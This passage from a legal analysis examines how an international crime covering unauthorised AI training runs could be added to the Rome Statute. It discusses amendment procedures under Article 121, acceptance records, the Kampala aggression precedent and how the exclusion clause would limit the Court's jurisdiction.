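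The 70 include several of the members that matter most for AI. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Brazil have accepted none of the seven amendments. France has accepted only the deletion of Article 124. Germany and the Netherlands have accepted all seven.

A state that has not accepted an amendment may not oppose it. Vanuatu leads the sponsorship of the ecocide proposal and Sierra Leone sponsors the slavery proposal, yet neither has accepted any amendment. Both helped lead the 2025 attempt to widen the Court's jurisdiction over aggression without having ratified the 2010 amendments on that crime. Small governments have few treaty lawyers and crowded parliamentary timetables, and those without blinding lasers rarely see a ban on them as urgent.

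Acceptance can also be partial. Article 120 prohibits reservations, but states still attach statements about how they read an amendment or where it applies. Verdragenbank records that the Czech Republic and New Zealand accepted the 2010 ban on expanding bullets on the understanding that it does not cover police work. Denmark excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands. A state accepting an AI crime might likewise attach its own reading of "training run", or exclude an overseas territory where a developer could build a data centre. The judges would have to decide how much weight to give such a statement.

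### What the record can and cannot predict for an AI crime

If the Assembly adopted an AI crime under the opt-in rule in December 2027, and the first state accepted it as quickly as first states accepted past amendments, the crime would take effect between late 2029 and late 2030. At first it would apply to one or two states, probably small European ones.

Acceptances slow down over time, so comparing amendments at the same age is a better guide to later growth than the averages are. Seven years after adoption, the six amendments under the opt-in rule each had 20 to 34 acceptances. Each acceptance takes effect after a year, so the amendments were in force for only 15 to 30 states at that point. An AI crime that followed the same pattern would apply to 12% to 24% of members by the end of 2034.

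The seven-eighths rule looks unworkable on any timetable relevant to AI. At 3.7 acceptances a year, the fastest average in the table, an amendment would need about 30 years to reach the required 110. At the pace of 2013, the best single year for the 2010 war-crimes amendment, it would still need nine years. Only 55 members have ever accepted an amendment, so at least 55 of the other 70 would have to accept one for the first time.

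States can move faster when they care about the result. As Manson pointed out, the Rome Statute got the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force within four years. A serious AI accident, or an agreement between the United States and China on limits for training, could make an AI crime a higher priority than undetectable fragments ever were. But even with a worldwide campaign behind it, the Rome Statute did not reach 110 members until 2009, eleven years after its adoption. The campaign for an AI crime would have to match one of the more successful treaty campaigns of recent decades to meet the seven-eighths threshold in the 2030s.

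The past rates are a much weaker guide to which states would accept. Five of the seven amendments deal with methods of warfare that most of the accepting governments had already renounced, so they gave up little by accepting. An AI crime would expose the heads of existing companies to prison. Governments with no AI industry might accept it quickly because they would give up nothing, while governments that host large developers would have a strong reason not to. Under the opt-in rule, the amendment could gain 40 acceptances and still leave out nearly every company capable of committing the crime.

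The older figures also do not reflect American pressure. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reported that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had promised to sanction organisations that work with the Court and to press its members to withdraw. Chad gave notice of withdrawal four days after a phone call in which, by Chad's account, a US official asked it to reconsider its membership. A government that accepted an AI crime would help criminalise the kind of decisions American executives make, and it could expect similar calls. Ireland and Finland have still deposited acceptances since the campaign began, but neither was accepting anything that threatened an American company.

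## Which paragraph would govern an AI development crime

Article 121(5) covers amendments to Articles 5, 6, 7 and 8. An AI development crime would probably go into a new article. Aggression already occupies Article 8 *bis*, so the new article would be Article 8 *ter*, or Article 8 *quater* if states adopted ecocide first. Paragraph 5 mentions neither article, and paragraph 4 governs almost every amendment that paragraph 5 leaves out. A literal reading could therefore put the new crime under paragraph 4's seven-eighths rule.

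The opt-in rule in paragraph 5 would probably apply, because states would also have to add the crime to the list in Article 5. States used paragraph 5 for the aggression amendments in 2010, even though its text fitted that case less well. But some provisions that drafters might want to attach to an AI crime, such as liability for companies, would still need paragraph 4.

### A new article and the list in Article 5

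One argument for paragraph 4 is that an Article 8 *ter* on AI, like Article 8 *bis*, would not change Article 8, which deals with war crimes. Reisinger Coracini (2025) explained in *Analysis and Open Discussion on Options Concerning Entry into Force* that labels such as "8 *bis*" only save drafters from renumbering every later article. Paragraph 4 is also the default rule, since it opens with "Except as provided in paragraph 5". Under paragraph 4, the AI crime would need 110 acceptances.

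Supporters might favor this reading because the crime could eventually cover every member, including those that host AI companies. Opponents might favor it too, if they expect the amendment never to reach the threshold.

The main reply is that defining the crime would not by itself let the Court try it. Article 5 gives the Court jurisdiction over "the following crimes" and lists four, so states would have to amend it to add a fifth. Clark (2007) wrote in *Possible Amendments for the First ICC Review Conference in 2009* that adding terrorism, his example, "seems fairly clearly to be governed by paragraph 5". The expert panel's draft in Stop Ecocide International's *Proposed Amendments to the Rome Statute* both adds "the crime of ecocide" to Article 5(1) and defines it in a new Article 8 *ter*.

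A strict reader could still apply paragraph 5 to the new line in Article 5 and paragraph 4 to the definition. The crime would then be listed in Article 5 for the first states to accept it, but the Court could not try it because the definition would still need 110 acceptances to take effect. Aggression was in a similar position from 1998 to 2010, but the Rome conference chose that deliberately and wrote a special clause to say so. Nothing suggests that the drafters of Article 121 wanted the same for every later crime.

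The history of paragraph 5 also counts against splitting the amendment. As adopted in July 1998, the paragraph mentioned only Article 5. According to Reisinger Coracini's earlier article, *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* (2008), Article 5 still contained the list of crimes and their definitions when the negotiators settled the wording. The definitions ended up in Articles 6 to 8, but paragraph 5 was not updated. The chairman of the conference's main committee called this an "inadvertent technical error", and a formal correction added the three missing articles. The four article numbers therefore reflect where the crimes stood in 1998, and are weak evidence that anyone wanted a different rule for a crime placed elsewhere.

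The purpose of paragraph 5 also supports applying it to an AI development crime. States wanted a say over which new crimes would apply to them, whichever article those crimes were placed in. At a 2005 meeting on aggression, one argument was that paragraph 5 was "intended to apply to the inclusion of new crimes" only. On that reading, paragraph 4 would govern changes to existing crimes, but paragraph 5 would still govern the addition of an AI crime.

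Practice also supports the opt-in rule, though no exact precedent exists because no amendment has yet added a crime to Article 5. States have adopted six amendments on crimes since 2010, all under paragraph 5. Five inserted text into Article 8, so there was no question about which paragraph applied. The sixth put aggression in a new article, but Article 5 already listed that crime.

### How Kampala settled the question for aggression

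The 1998 text of Article 5(2) allowed the Court to try aggression once states had adopted "a provision" defining it and setting the conditions for jurisdiction. That provision had to be adopted "in accordance with articles 121 and 123", which did not settle whether paragraph 4 or 5 of Article 121 would bring it into force. The conference's closing document did not settle this either, since it instructed only that the provisions enter into force under "the relevant provisions of this Statute" (quoted in Kreß and von Holtzendorff, 2010, *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression*).

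Delegates argued for years about how the aggression amendment should take effect. Some thought no ratification was necessary, because every member had accepted jurisdiction over aggression when it joined and Article 5(2) required only that the provision be "adopted". Opponents of applying Article 121(5) objected that it would in effect let states make reservations, which Article 120 forbids.

One delegation proposed using the two paragraphs in sequence. The amendment would first bind only the states that accepted it, then bind all states parties once seven eighths of them had accepted. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2009) records that most of those who spoke rejected this. They considered the paragraphs mutually exclusive, partly because of the opening words of paragraph 4.

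At Kampala, Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland suggested dividing the amendments so that the rules for cases referred by the Security Council would take effect under paragraph 5 and those for other cases under paragraph 4. As Manson recounted, Japan objected that the way a case reaches the Court was not a sound legal basis for using different procedures. Japan later suggested amending Article 121 itself to create a special procedure for aggression, but many doubted that this could be done quickly.

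The final package made seven changes to the treaty:

- It deleted Article 5(2).
- It added the definition of aggression in Article 8 *bis*.
- It added Articles 15 *bis* and 15 *ter* on jurisdiction.
- It added a paragraph to Article 25 limiting the crime to people who control or direct a state's political or military action.
- It updated Article 9, on the Elements of Crimes, and Article 20, on double trials, to mention the new definition.

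Only the first change was to Articles 5 to 8, but the ICC Review Conference decided that all the amendments would enter into force "in accordance with article 121, paragraph 5".

Reisinger Coracini described the deletion of Article 5(2) as "formal, albeit unnecessary", but it gave states a textual basis for using paragraph 5. In her view, the deletion could not legally justify bringing in the purely procedural articles the same way. States did that because they shared an understanding that everything on aggression belonged together. GIPA, an institute that campaigns for wider jurisdiction over the crime, similarly says in its *Questions & Answers* (2025) that no single rule fit neatly, and that states did not want to use different rules for different parts or to rewrite Article 121.

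Reisinger Coracini and GIPA hold that the conference adopted only the first sentence of paragraph 5, the opt-in rule. Manson thought the conference could not adopt that rule without the exclusion clause in the second sentence. The disagreement affects which members' leaders the Court can try.

Kampala is a strong precedent for the core of an AI crime. If deleting a spent paragraph of Article 5 was enough to make Article 121(5) apply, adding a fifth crime to Article 5 should be too. The precedent is weaker for any procedural changes that accompany the new crime. In 2010 states were carrying out a task that Article 5(2) had given them, which included setting the conditions for jurisdiction, but they have no such mandate for AI. GIPA was careful to claim support for the flexible approach "at least" for a crime that was already in the treaty in 1998.

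### The choice left open in 2025

The question of which paragraph applies arose again with the plan to give the Court its ordinary jurisdiction over aggression. The plan would change only Article 15 *bis*, which is not one of the four articles listed in paragraph 5. GIPA's *Proposal for the Amendment of the Conditions*, a model resolution with a commentary, puts both paragraph numbers in brackets for states to choose between and includes a transitional rule for each. Under paragraph 4, the 2010 rules would continue to bind the states that had ratified them until the new ones took effect for everyone. Under paragraph 5, each state would switch when it ratified the new text.

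Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu, which later sponsored the amendment, drafted separate texts for paragraph 4 and paragraph 5 in a discussion paper, *Harmonizing the ICC's Jurisdiction over all Four Rome Statute Crimes* (2024). The paragraph 4 version mostly deleted the special limits on aggression. The paragraph 5 version stated that acceptance by either the territorial state or the suspect's state would be enough. Without those words, a court might apply the exclusion clause and require both.

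The five sponsors submitted almost exactly the second text in April 2025, but without brackets or any clause on entry into force. According to Reisinger Coracini, they deliberately omitted the clause because members disagreed about how the amendment should enter into force. In June 2025, Liechtenstein tried to fill the gap with a draft resolution under which the amendment would take effect for each accepting state one year after that state deposits its acceptance. This is the rule in the first sentence of paragraph 5, but the draft did not name the paragraph.

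The supporters all wanted wider jurisdiction but had reasons to prefer different routes. The plain text supported those who favoured paragraph 4, because the amendment changed jurisdiction without changing the definition of aggression. Paragraph 4 would also treat all members equally, and some states thought its high threshold would protect the amendment's legitimacy.

The case for paragraph 5 was partly practical. Few people expected the 110 acceptances that paragraph 4 would require, and GIPA warned that paragraph 4 could make the amendment "dead letter law". There was also a legal argument that states should change a provision by the procedure they had used to create it. Reisinger Coracini found both routes plausible and thought members had some discretion to choose.

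Paragraph 4 was awkward too, because once enough states had accepted the new rules on jurisdiction, those rules would bind members that had never accepted the definition of aggression. The Assembly of States Parties recorded the view that this would make it "virtually impossible for the Court to proceed". The July 2025 session put off the decision on the amendment, so the dispute remains unresolved.

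Some delegates thought the Assembly could design its own procedure. Under the Vienna Convention, judges interpreting a treaty take into account later agreements between the parties about what it means. But others in the working group pointed out that only a decision by consensus would count as such an agreement.

How the Assembly adopts the crime could matter in the first AI trial. Suppose 84 members voted to adopt it under paragraph 5 and 41 voted against. Years later, a defendant could argue that paragraph 4 was the correct route and that, without 110 acceptances, the crime was not yet in force. The judges would probably reject the argument because the amendment had changed Article 5. If the Assembly had adopted the crime by consensus instead, they could also cite an agreement among all the members.

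### The parts of an AI crime

An AI amendment could contain several parts, and they would not all take the same route.

| Part | Where it would go | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| The crime's entry in the list | Article 5(1) | 121(5) |
| The definition | New Article 8 *ter* | 121(5), though a literal reading favours 121(4) |
| A lower mental standard | The definition | Same as the definition |
| Planning or preparing an illegal run | The definition | Same as the definition |
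| Updated references to the list of crimes | Articles 9 and 20 | 121(5) if states follow Kampala, otherwise 121(4) |
| Companies as defendants | Articles 25 and 77 | 121(4) |
| New grounds for jurisdiction | Article 12 | 121(4) |
| Technical detail | Elements of Crimes | Two-thirds vote in the Assembly, with no ratification |

#### The mental standard

Article 30 normally requires a prosecutor to prove intent and knowledge, which includes awareness of the relevant circumstances. In the test case, the prosecutor would have to prove that the head of the laboratory knew that the run exceeded the limit and that nobody had authorised it. Someone who suspected that a run was too large but chose not to check might therefore escape conviction.

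Drafters could close that gap by writing into Article 8 *ter* that awareness of a substantial risk is enough. They would not need to amend Article 30, because it begins "Unless otherwise provided". The ecocide draft also sets its own standard, knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage. Amending Article 30 itself would be a mistake, because it would require the procedure in paragraph 4 of Article 121 and could lower the standard for genocide and the other existing crimes.

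Preparation works the same way. The definition of aggression covers the "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of an attack, so the treaty already has a model for including earlier stages in the crime. If states put incitement or conspiracy in Article 25, the general article on responsibility, the seven-eighths rule in Article 121(4) would apply. *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* gives the example of incitement to genocide, which the treaty covers only in its general part and which therefore falls under that rule.

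#### Company liability

Article 25(1) limits the Court to natural persons and, unlike Article 30, does not allow for exceptions elsewhere in the treaty. A sentence in Article 8 *ter* allowing prosecutors to charge companies would contradict Article 25(1). States would have to amend Article 25, and Article 121(4) would govern that amendment.

The penalties would have to change too. Article 77 allows a fine only "in addition to imprisonment", and the Court cannot imprison a company. The Statute would also need rules on who represents a company at trial and how the judges decide what it knew.

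France and Solomon Islands proposed corporate criminal liability at Rome, partly because convicting a company could help victims obtain compensation, but they abandoned the proposal when it did not attract consensus. Clark noted that later treaties on corruption and organised crime had accepted such liability, and he quoted a suggestion to limit the Court's version to profit-making organisations. This narrower liability would reassure governments worried about prosecutions of public bodies or liberation movements, and it would still cover most large AI developers.

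Sponsors might cite the 2010 Kampala amendments as precedent for avoiding the seven-eighths rule, because those amendments also changed Article 25 and still entered into force under paragraph 5. But that change narrowed liability by confining aggression to people in control of a state's actions, while a company clause would add a new kind of defendant. States might agree by consensus to treat the clause as part of the new crime's package, but without consensus a company could argue strongly that the clause was not in force.

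It would be safer to adopt the crime and the company clause as separate amendments. The crime could then take effect for individuals in the first state to accept it, while the company clause would take effect only after 110 acceptances. If both were in a single amendment under paragraph 4, the Court could not prosecute executives for the crime until 110 states had accepted the amendment.

#### Jurisdiction

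Article 12 requires a link to the state where the crime took place or the suspect's state of nationality. Clark described proposals to add the state holding the suspect or the state whose nationals were victims, as well as American proposals to restrict jurisdiction further. Any of these changes would fall under paragraph 4, because Article 12 is not among the four articles that paragraph 5 covers. In 2025, the Assembly of States Parties reported a general understanding that changes to jurisdiction fall outside paragraph 5.

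States could leave Article 12 unchanged by writing special rules for AI into a new article, as they did for aggression in Article 15 *bis*. If the new article expanded jurisdiction, it would invite the objection some delegations raised in 2025, when they argued that changing Article 15 *bis* would in effect amend Article 12(3). As in 2025, states would also lack the mandate they had in 2010.

The remaining changes are minor ones, adding Article 8 *ter* to Articles 9 and 20(3). Article 20(3) generally prevents the Court from retrying someone whom another court has tried for the same conduct, but it lists the existing crimes by article number. Without the addition, a person whom a national court had tried for an illegal run might lack that protection.

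### Putting the crime inside an existing article

Sponsors could avoid the dispute over new articles by adding AI development to the crimes against humanity in Article 7. The drafting would also be simpler, because Articles 5, 9 and 20 already cover Article 7. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor quotes a similar call to make the destruction of ecosystems a crime under that article.

But the opt-in rule would undoubtedly apply to a crime added to Article 7, because paragraph 5 names that article. A government that did not want the crime could decline the amendment just as easily.

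Article 7 also fits the conduct badly. The acts it lists are crimes against humanity only when committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must know of the attack. A company training a model in a data centre is not carrying out such an attack. If sponsors kept that requirement, the new offence would almost never apply. If they made an exception for AI, the offence would lack the element that all the other crimes in the article share, and they would still be amending Article 7.

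The annex of forbidden weapons mentioned in Article 8(2)(b)(xx), which is still empty, would not help with AI development. The provision punishes only the use of weapons in wars between states, and only weapons already subject to a comprehensive ban. Clark was inclined to think that adding a weapon to the annex would carry out what Article 8 already foresees without amending it, in which case the opt-in rule might not apply.

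### Why the Elements of Crimes cannot create the offence

The Assembly can amend the Elements of Crimes, which spell out what a prosecutor must prove, without ratification by any state, so they appear to offer a way around Article 121. Any member state, the prosecutor or an absolute majority of the judges can propose an amendment, and adopting it takes a two-thirds majority of the Assembly's members, currently 84 votes.

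Under Article 9, states cannot create a crime by amending the Elements of Crimes. The Elements only "assist the Court in the interpretation and application" of crimes that the treaty already defines, and they must be consistent with the treaty. If the Assembly added unauthorised AI training to the Elements for crimes against humanity, the judges would still have to decide whether the conduct met the definition in Article 7. Article 22 also bars them from convicting anyone of an offence that the treaty does not contain.

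Once states had created the crime, the Assembly could use the Elements to specify when several computations count as one training run, or how to measure runs spread across several data centres. It could revise the Elements without another round of ratifications. Lawyers disagree about whether the Elements alone can set a lower mental standard than Article 30, although the Elements on child soldiers already allow a conviction if the accused "should have known" that a recruit was under 15. Sponsors who wanted a lower standard would be safer putting it in Article 8 *ter*.

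Every member can vote on the Elements, even if it has not accepted the crime. A government that kept its own AI companies outside the offence could therefore help decide what counts as a training run for everyone else.

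## Member states that do not accept the amendment

A member state that does not accept the amendment adding an AI development crime remains bound by the rest of the treaty, but Article 121(5) bars the Court from exercising jurisdiction over the new crime when it is committed by that state's nationals or on its territory. On the usual reading, this applies even if another state with a link to the case has accepted the amendment.

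Lawyers have argued about the clause for years, mostly over the crime of aggression. The best arguments against the usual reading depend on features of aggression that an AI crime would not share.

### The wording of the exclusion clause

The clause applies "in respect of a State Party which has not accepted the amendment", so a government keeps the protection until it deposits its acceptance, even if it voted for the AI crime in the Assembly or let it pass by consensus. Other rules apply to people from non-member states.

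The words "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" leave the judges no discretion. Article 19(1) requires them to satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction in every case, so a suspect would not need to raise the point. Manson stressed the difference between having jurisdiction over a crime and being able to exercise it, as in the years when Article 5 listed aggression but the Court could not yet try it.

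That difference could matter if a state accepts late. Suppose a British director orders an illegal training run in Germany in 2030, when Germany has accepted the AI crime and the United Kingdom has not. The United Kingdom accepts it in 2032. A prosecutor could argue in 2033 that the bar no longer applies, because the United Kingdom is no longer a state that "has not accepted" the amendment. The defence would reply that the bar covered the director at the time of the run. The clause does not give a date for judging whether a state has accepted, so the judges would have to choose one.

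The bar applies only to "a crime covered by the amendment". A British director who supplied an AI system in order to help someone commit one of the older crimes could still be tried for that assistance, even if the training run that produced the system fell under the new crime.

"Nationals" here means people, because the Court cannot try companies. Where a company is registered makes no difference. If Germany had accepted the crime and Britain had not, the clause would not protect the German head of a British company who ordered an illegal run at a data centre in Germany. It would protect the British head of a German company who gave the same order.

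A director with German and British passports is a British national, so on the plain words of the clause the bar applies. A director who became British only after the run would probably not benefit from it, because the clause refers to crimes "committed by" nationals, which suggests nationality at the time of the crime.

The phrase "or on its territory" extends the protection to everyone in the non-accepting state, whatever their nationality. The protection appears not to cover ships and aircraft registered there, because Article 12 lists them separately from territory and the exclusion clause does not mention them. A German who directed a run on a British-registered ship on the high seas might therefore face trial as a German national, although the Court would have no jurisdiction over the same run in Manchester.

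### How the clause cuts into Article 12

Article 12(2) allows a trial if either the state on whose territory the crime occurred or the accused's state of nationality consents. The exclusion clause uses the same two links, but it prevents a trial if either state is a member that has not accepted the amendment.

A member state can therefore be subject to the Court's jurisdiction over the existing crimes but not over the new one. If a British citizen commits a war crime in Germany, the Court has jurisdiction through both the suspect's nationality and the territory where the crime took place. If the same person directs an illegal training run in Germany, Germany's acceptance of the AI crime does not give the Court jurisdiction, because the United Kingdom has not accepted it.

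The United Kingdom would keep its other rights as a member, including the right to refer situations to the prosecutor. Reisinger Coracini noted in *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* that, oddly, a member that has not accepted an amendment can still ask the Court to investigate the amended crime. The United Kingdom could refer an illegal run by a German company in Germany while its own executives remained outside the offence.

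The United Kingdom's duty to help with such a case is less clear. Article 86 requires members to cooperate fully in the investigation and prosecution of crimes within the Court's jurisdiction. For aggression, one argument is that members took on this duty when they joined, because the Statute already listed the crime. If the amendments created the duty instead, it binds only the states that accept them, as Reisinger Coracini (2017) explained in the second part of *The Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression Before Activation*. The Statute did not list AI development when the United Kingdom joined, so if a German director fled to London after an illegal run in Germany, the British government could argue that it had no duty to arrest them.

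### Four training runs

Suppose the AI crime has been in force for Germany for several years, but the United Kingdom has not accepted it. A director orders an unauthorised run above the limit, and Germany refers the matter to the Court. The table shows when the Court could try the director under two readings. On the strict reading, the exclusion clause bars a trial if either state is a member that has not accepted the amendment. On the one-state reading, acceptance by one state is enough, as it would be under Article 12.

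| Director's nationality | Run in Germany (accepting) | Run in the United Kingdom (non-accepting) |
|---|---|---|
| German | Trial possible on both readings | Trial possible only on the one-state reading |
| British | Trial possible only on the one-state reading | No trial on either reading |

The German director of a run in Frankfurt has no defence based on the exclusion clause, because Germany has accepted the crime and both the director's nationality and the location of the run connect the case to Germany. The clause does protect the British director of a run in Manchester, since both connections are to the United Kingdom, which has not accepted the crime.

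The hardest case for a host government is a British director who oversees a training run in Frankfurt when Germany has accepted the amendment and the United Kingdom has not. On the strict reading of Article 121(5), the Court could not try the director, even though the conduct took place on German soil and managers at a German company could go to prison for the same thing. German courts could try the director if Germany had made the conduct an offence in its own law and could obtain custody of the suspect.

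If a German company moved its training run to Manchester, the Court would not have jurisdiction over its German director either, under the strict reading. The United Kingdom would provide this shelter simply by not accepting the amendment. It would also give up some protection for itself, because the Court could not step in if a foreign company carried out a dangerous run in Britain against the government's wishes. Accepting the crime afterwards might come too late for that run.

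The two readings lead to different results only when the suspect is not a national of the state where the run takes place. Most executives probably work in their own country, so the dispute would matter mainly for companies with foreign executives or data centres abroad.

The two readings give very different results for those cases, even on a rough count. With 125 members, there are 125 × 125 = 15,625 combinations of a suspect's nationality and the place of the crime. If 30 members accepted the crime, the strict reading would cover only the 30 × 30 = 900 combinations in which both states had accepted, or about 6%. The one-state reading would exclude only the 95 × 95 combinations in which neither state had accepted, so it would cover 6,600, or 42%. With 50 accepting members, the shares would be 16% and 64%. These figures treat every combination as equally likely, which greatly overstates the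 number of cross-border cases. Still, early acceptances would add little to the Court's jurisdiction under the strict reading, because with 30 acceptances the Court could prosecute a suspect from an accepting state only for crimes committed in 30 of the 125 member states.

### Reisinger Coracini's narrower reading

Reisinger Coracini's 2008 paper *'Amended Most Serious Crimes'* argued that lawyers were reading the clause too broadly and proposed an interpretation that fits the Court's ordinary rules on jurisdiction. On such a reading, the Court could not rely on a link to the non-accepting state, but it could still rely on a link to an accepting one. The British director in Frankfurt and the German director in Manchester could then both face trial.

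Reisinger Coracini's case rests on the structure and purpose of the treaty. Article 5 limits the Court to the most serious crimes of international concern. *The Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression Before Activation* (2017) restated her argument that a crime either meets that standard or should not be in the treaty at all. If it does, she saw no good reason to give the Court weaker jurisdiction over it just because states added it later.

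She supported this with the 2010 war-crimes amendment, which extended the existing ban on poison, gas and expanding bullets from wars between states to civil wars. On the strict reading, if a volunteer from a non-accepting member joined a rebel group in an accepting state and fired expanding bullets, the Court could not try the volunteer. If the volunteer's country sent its army to fight the government, the war would become international, and the Court could try a soldier who used the same bullets. The non-accepting member also loses protection, because the Court can act if someone uses the bullets on its territory in an international war but not in a civil war.

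The bullets were already illegal in one kind of war, so it is odd that the strict reading treats the same conduct differently in another. The example works less well for AI, because directing a training run is not a crime under the Rome Statute in any setting, and a non-accepting member would lose no protection that it had before.

Her broader argument would apply to AI, but it conflicts with the purpose of the opt-in rule, which states wanted so that they could decide for themselves which new crimes would apply to them. A member that had voted against the AI crime would be unlikely to accept that the vote had settled the question of its seriousness.

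The narrower reading also gives the second sentence of Article 121(5) little effect. The first sentence already limits an amendment's entry into force to the states that accept it, so a non-accepting state could not easily provide the jurisdictional link for a trial. In ICC Forum's *An Analysis of why the ICC does not have Jurisdiction* (2018), the international lawyer Dapo Akande relied on the principle that an interpretation should not make part of a treaty redundant. He wrote that it is unclear what the second sentence means if it is not an exception to Article 12.

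Akande also compared the clause with Article 124, which lets a state exempt itself for seven years from the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed "by its nationals or on its territory". Lawyers seem to agree that either nationality or territory is enough for that exemption to apply. It would be strange if nearly identical words in Article 121 required both.

In 2017, Reisinger Coracini still held her view but described it as a minority position that negotiators had not taken up. She said the overwhelming view was that the clause sets a separate rule for amended crimes. Drafters of an AI crime would take a considerable risk by relying on the Court to adopt her view.

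### The dispute over aggression

The main dispute after the Kampala conference was whether the exclusion clause applied to the aggression amendments at all. Lawyers including Akande, Manson and Andreas Zimmermann thought it did, and concluded that the Court could not try the leaders of a member that had not accepted the amendments. Claus Kreß, an adviser to the German delegation, and Reisinger Coracini thought the victim state's acceptance could be enough to give the Court jurisdiction. Under the Kampala text, an aggressor state could prevent this by lodging a declaration opting out.

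Kreß set out the two positions in *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression* (2018). Supporters of the one-state reading pointed to the old Article 5(2), which required states to set "the conditions" for trying aggression. They read this as a special mandate that allowed the Kampala conference to set conditions that differed from the exclusion clause.

They also asked why a state would need to opt out of a crime that did not apply to it until it opted in. The Kampala resolution noted that a state could opt out even before accepting the amendments. Manson, who favours the strict reading, admitted finding this passage "troubling". According to Reisinger Coracini, Kenya and Guatemala have both opted out without accepting the amendments. On the strict reading, neither needed to, though they may have done so out of caution.

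Akande replied that an opt-out could be useful to a state that accepted the amendments. Such a state might want to help reach the 30 acceptances needed to activate the crime, or to have the Court's protection if another state attacked it, without exposing its own leaders to prosecution. This answers the charge that the opt-out would be pointless, but it does not fully explain why the conference expected some states to opt out before accepting the amendments.

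The deeper disagreement was about consent. Zimmermann argued in a 2012 article that an amendment cannot, in principle, change the position of states that decide not to join it. The strict side held that the exclusion clause gave every member a right in 1998, and that the states at Kampala could not take that right away from members that did not accept the amendment.

Reisinger Coracini answered that binding a state is different from trying one of its citizens. When the Court tries a foreigner for a crime committed on a member's territory, the foreigner's state takes on no new obligation. The consent rule in treaty law concerns obligations between states, so in her view it does not decide whom a criminal court may try. This is a good answer to the general point about consent, but the exclusion clause expressly restricts the Court's jurisdiction over individuals, so she still needed the special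 mandate in Article 5(2) to set the clause aside.

Akande had a strong reply to the argument that members had accepted jurisdiction over aggression by joining the Statute. They had accepted jurisdiction over war crimes in the same way, yet at Kampala they agreed that the exclusion clause would apply to the new war crimes. The preamble to the resolution adding those crimes recorded their understanding that the Court could not prosecute them when committed by a non-accepting member's nationals or on that member's territory.

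### The December 2017 resolution

The Assembly faced this dispute in December 2017, when it decided whether to activate the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom had submitted a paper in March 2017 supporting the strict reading. Liechtenstein, Argentina, Botswana, Samoa, Slovenia and Switzerland submitted papers supporting the opposing reading. At the time of the decision, 35 members, fewer than 30%, had accepted the aggression amendments.

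More than 30 delegations wanted to activate the crime and leave the legal question to the judges. Many supporters of the strict reading did not want to risk a ruling against them. Kreß thought their obvious fear of such a ruling confirmed the strength of the opposing case. But a government can reasonably want certainty even when it expects to win.

Akande and Kreß disagreed about the law but drafted a compromise together. Under it, a state could tell the Court that it held the strict view, and if the judges later rejected that view, they would treat the statement as an opt-out. Brazil, Portugal and New Zealand proposed a list of states whose nationals and territory would be exempt. France and the United Kingdom rejected both proposals and insisted that the Assembly endorse their interpretation.

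The states that favored the strict reading largely prevailed. The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus in the early hours of 15 December as resolution ICC-ASP/16/Res.5. Paragraph 2 of the Assembly's draft, *Activation of the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression* (2017), "confirms" the strict reading: in cases that begin with a referral by a member state or on the prosecutor's own initiative, the Court may not try aggression "by a national or on the territory of" a member that has not accepted the amendments.

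Paragraph 3 "reaffirms" Article 40(1) of the treaty, which makes the judges independent in their work, and Article 119(1), which leaves disputes about the Court's judicial functions to the Court. Supporters of the one-state reading secured this paragraph as a reminder that the judges would make the final decision. France, with British support, tried to move it to the preamble, and the session nearly collapsed over this before both governments gave way.

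### How far the resolution binds the judges

The resolution does not automatically bind the judges. Only an amendment can change the treaty, and the Assembly did not adopt the resolution as one. Its legal force depends mainly on whether it counts as a later agreement among the member states on what the treaty means.

The usual objection is that the states' consensus did not reflect agreement on the law. The International Law Commission has warned that a decision by consensus does not necessarily mean that states agree on its substance. A state may let a text pass because blocking it would be worse, as in December 2017, when objecting would have delayed activation indefinitely. After states adopted the text without a vote, Liechtenstein declared its "firm view" that the Court "must and will apply the law contained in the Kampala amendments". *ASP Plenary Meetings* (2018), an observer's account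 by the Public International Law & Policy Group, reports that no state that spoke said it was "genuinely happy with the text".

Akande added that a later agreement on interpretation needs the support of all the parties, and some members were absent when the Assembly adopted the resolution. Even a genuine agreement might not bind the judges, because the Vienna Convention does not fix how much weight such an agreement carries. The International Law Commission once treated these agreements as authoritative, but more recently it has said that interpreters should give them appropriate weight, not necessarily treat them as binding.

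The resolution still has some value for the strict side. Akande and Tzanakopoulos (2018), in *Treaty law and ICC jurisdiction over the crime of aggression*, called it "highly relevant" to interpretation, though not necessarily binding, and concluded that the strict reading was correct anyway. Judges can also use such a resolution to confirm a meaning they have already reached from the treaty's text, or to help resolve an ambiguity. On that approach, the resolution strengthens a reading that the text already supports.

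GIPA, the institute Jennifer Trahan works with, reported in its *Questions & Answers* that some still consider the resolution too weak to override the Kampala text. On their view, acceptance by either the victim or the aggressor state would be enough to give the Court jurisdiction. In June 2025, Reisinger Coracini described the question as one for the Court, which has never had to decide it in an aggression case.

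If the Court had to rule on the question, the judges would have good reasons to follow the resolution. The plain wording of the exclusion clause supports it, and a different ruling would expose leaders to prosecution after their states had been told in writing that they were exempt. But the Court could reach the opposite result without formally defying the Assembly, because the same resolution affirms the judges' independence. Kreß wondered whether France and the United Kingdom would have gained more certainty from the compromise they rejected, which would have protected them whichever reading the Court chose.

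### What carries over to an AI crime

Paragraph 2 of the resolution concerns only the aggression amendments, so it would not apply directly to an AI crime. It could still serve as evidence of how members understand Article 121(5), because the Assembly presented the strict reading as following from the Rome Statute and cited that article in the resolution's preamble. The number of states that disagreed weakens this evidence, though they disagreed mainly about aggression.

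The Kampala resolution on war crimes is a better precedent than the aggression amendments. Members applied the exclusion clause to an ordinary amendment, without the special complications of aggression or a comparable dispute over the clause. An AI crime would be similar in the respect that matters, because it would apply to each member only if that member accepted it.

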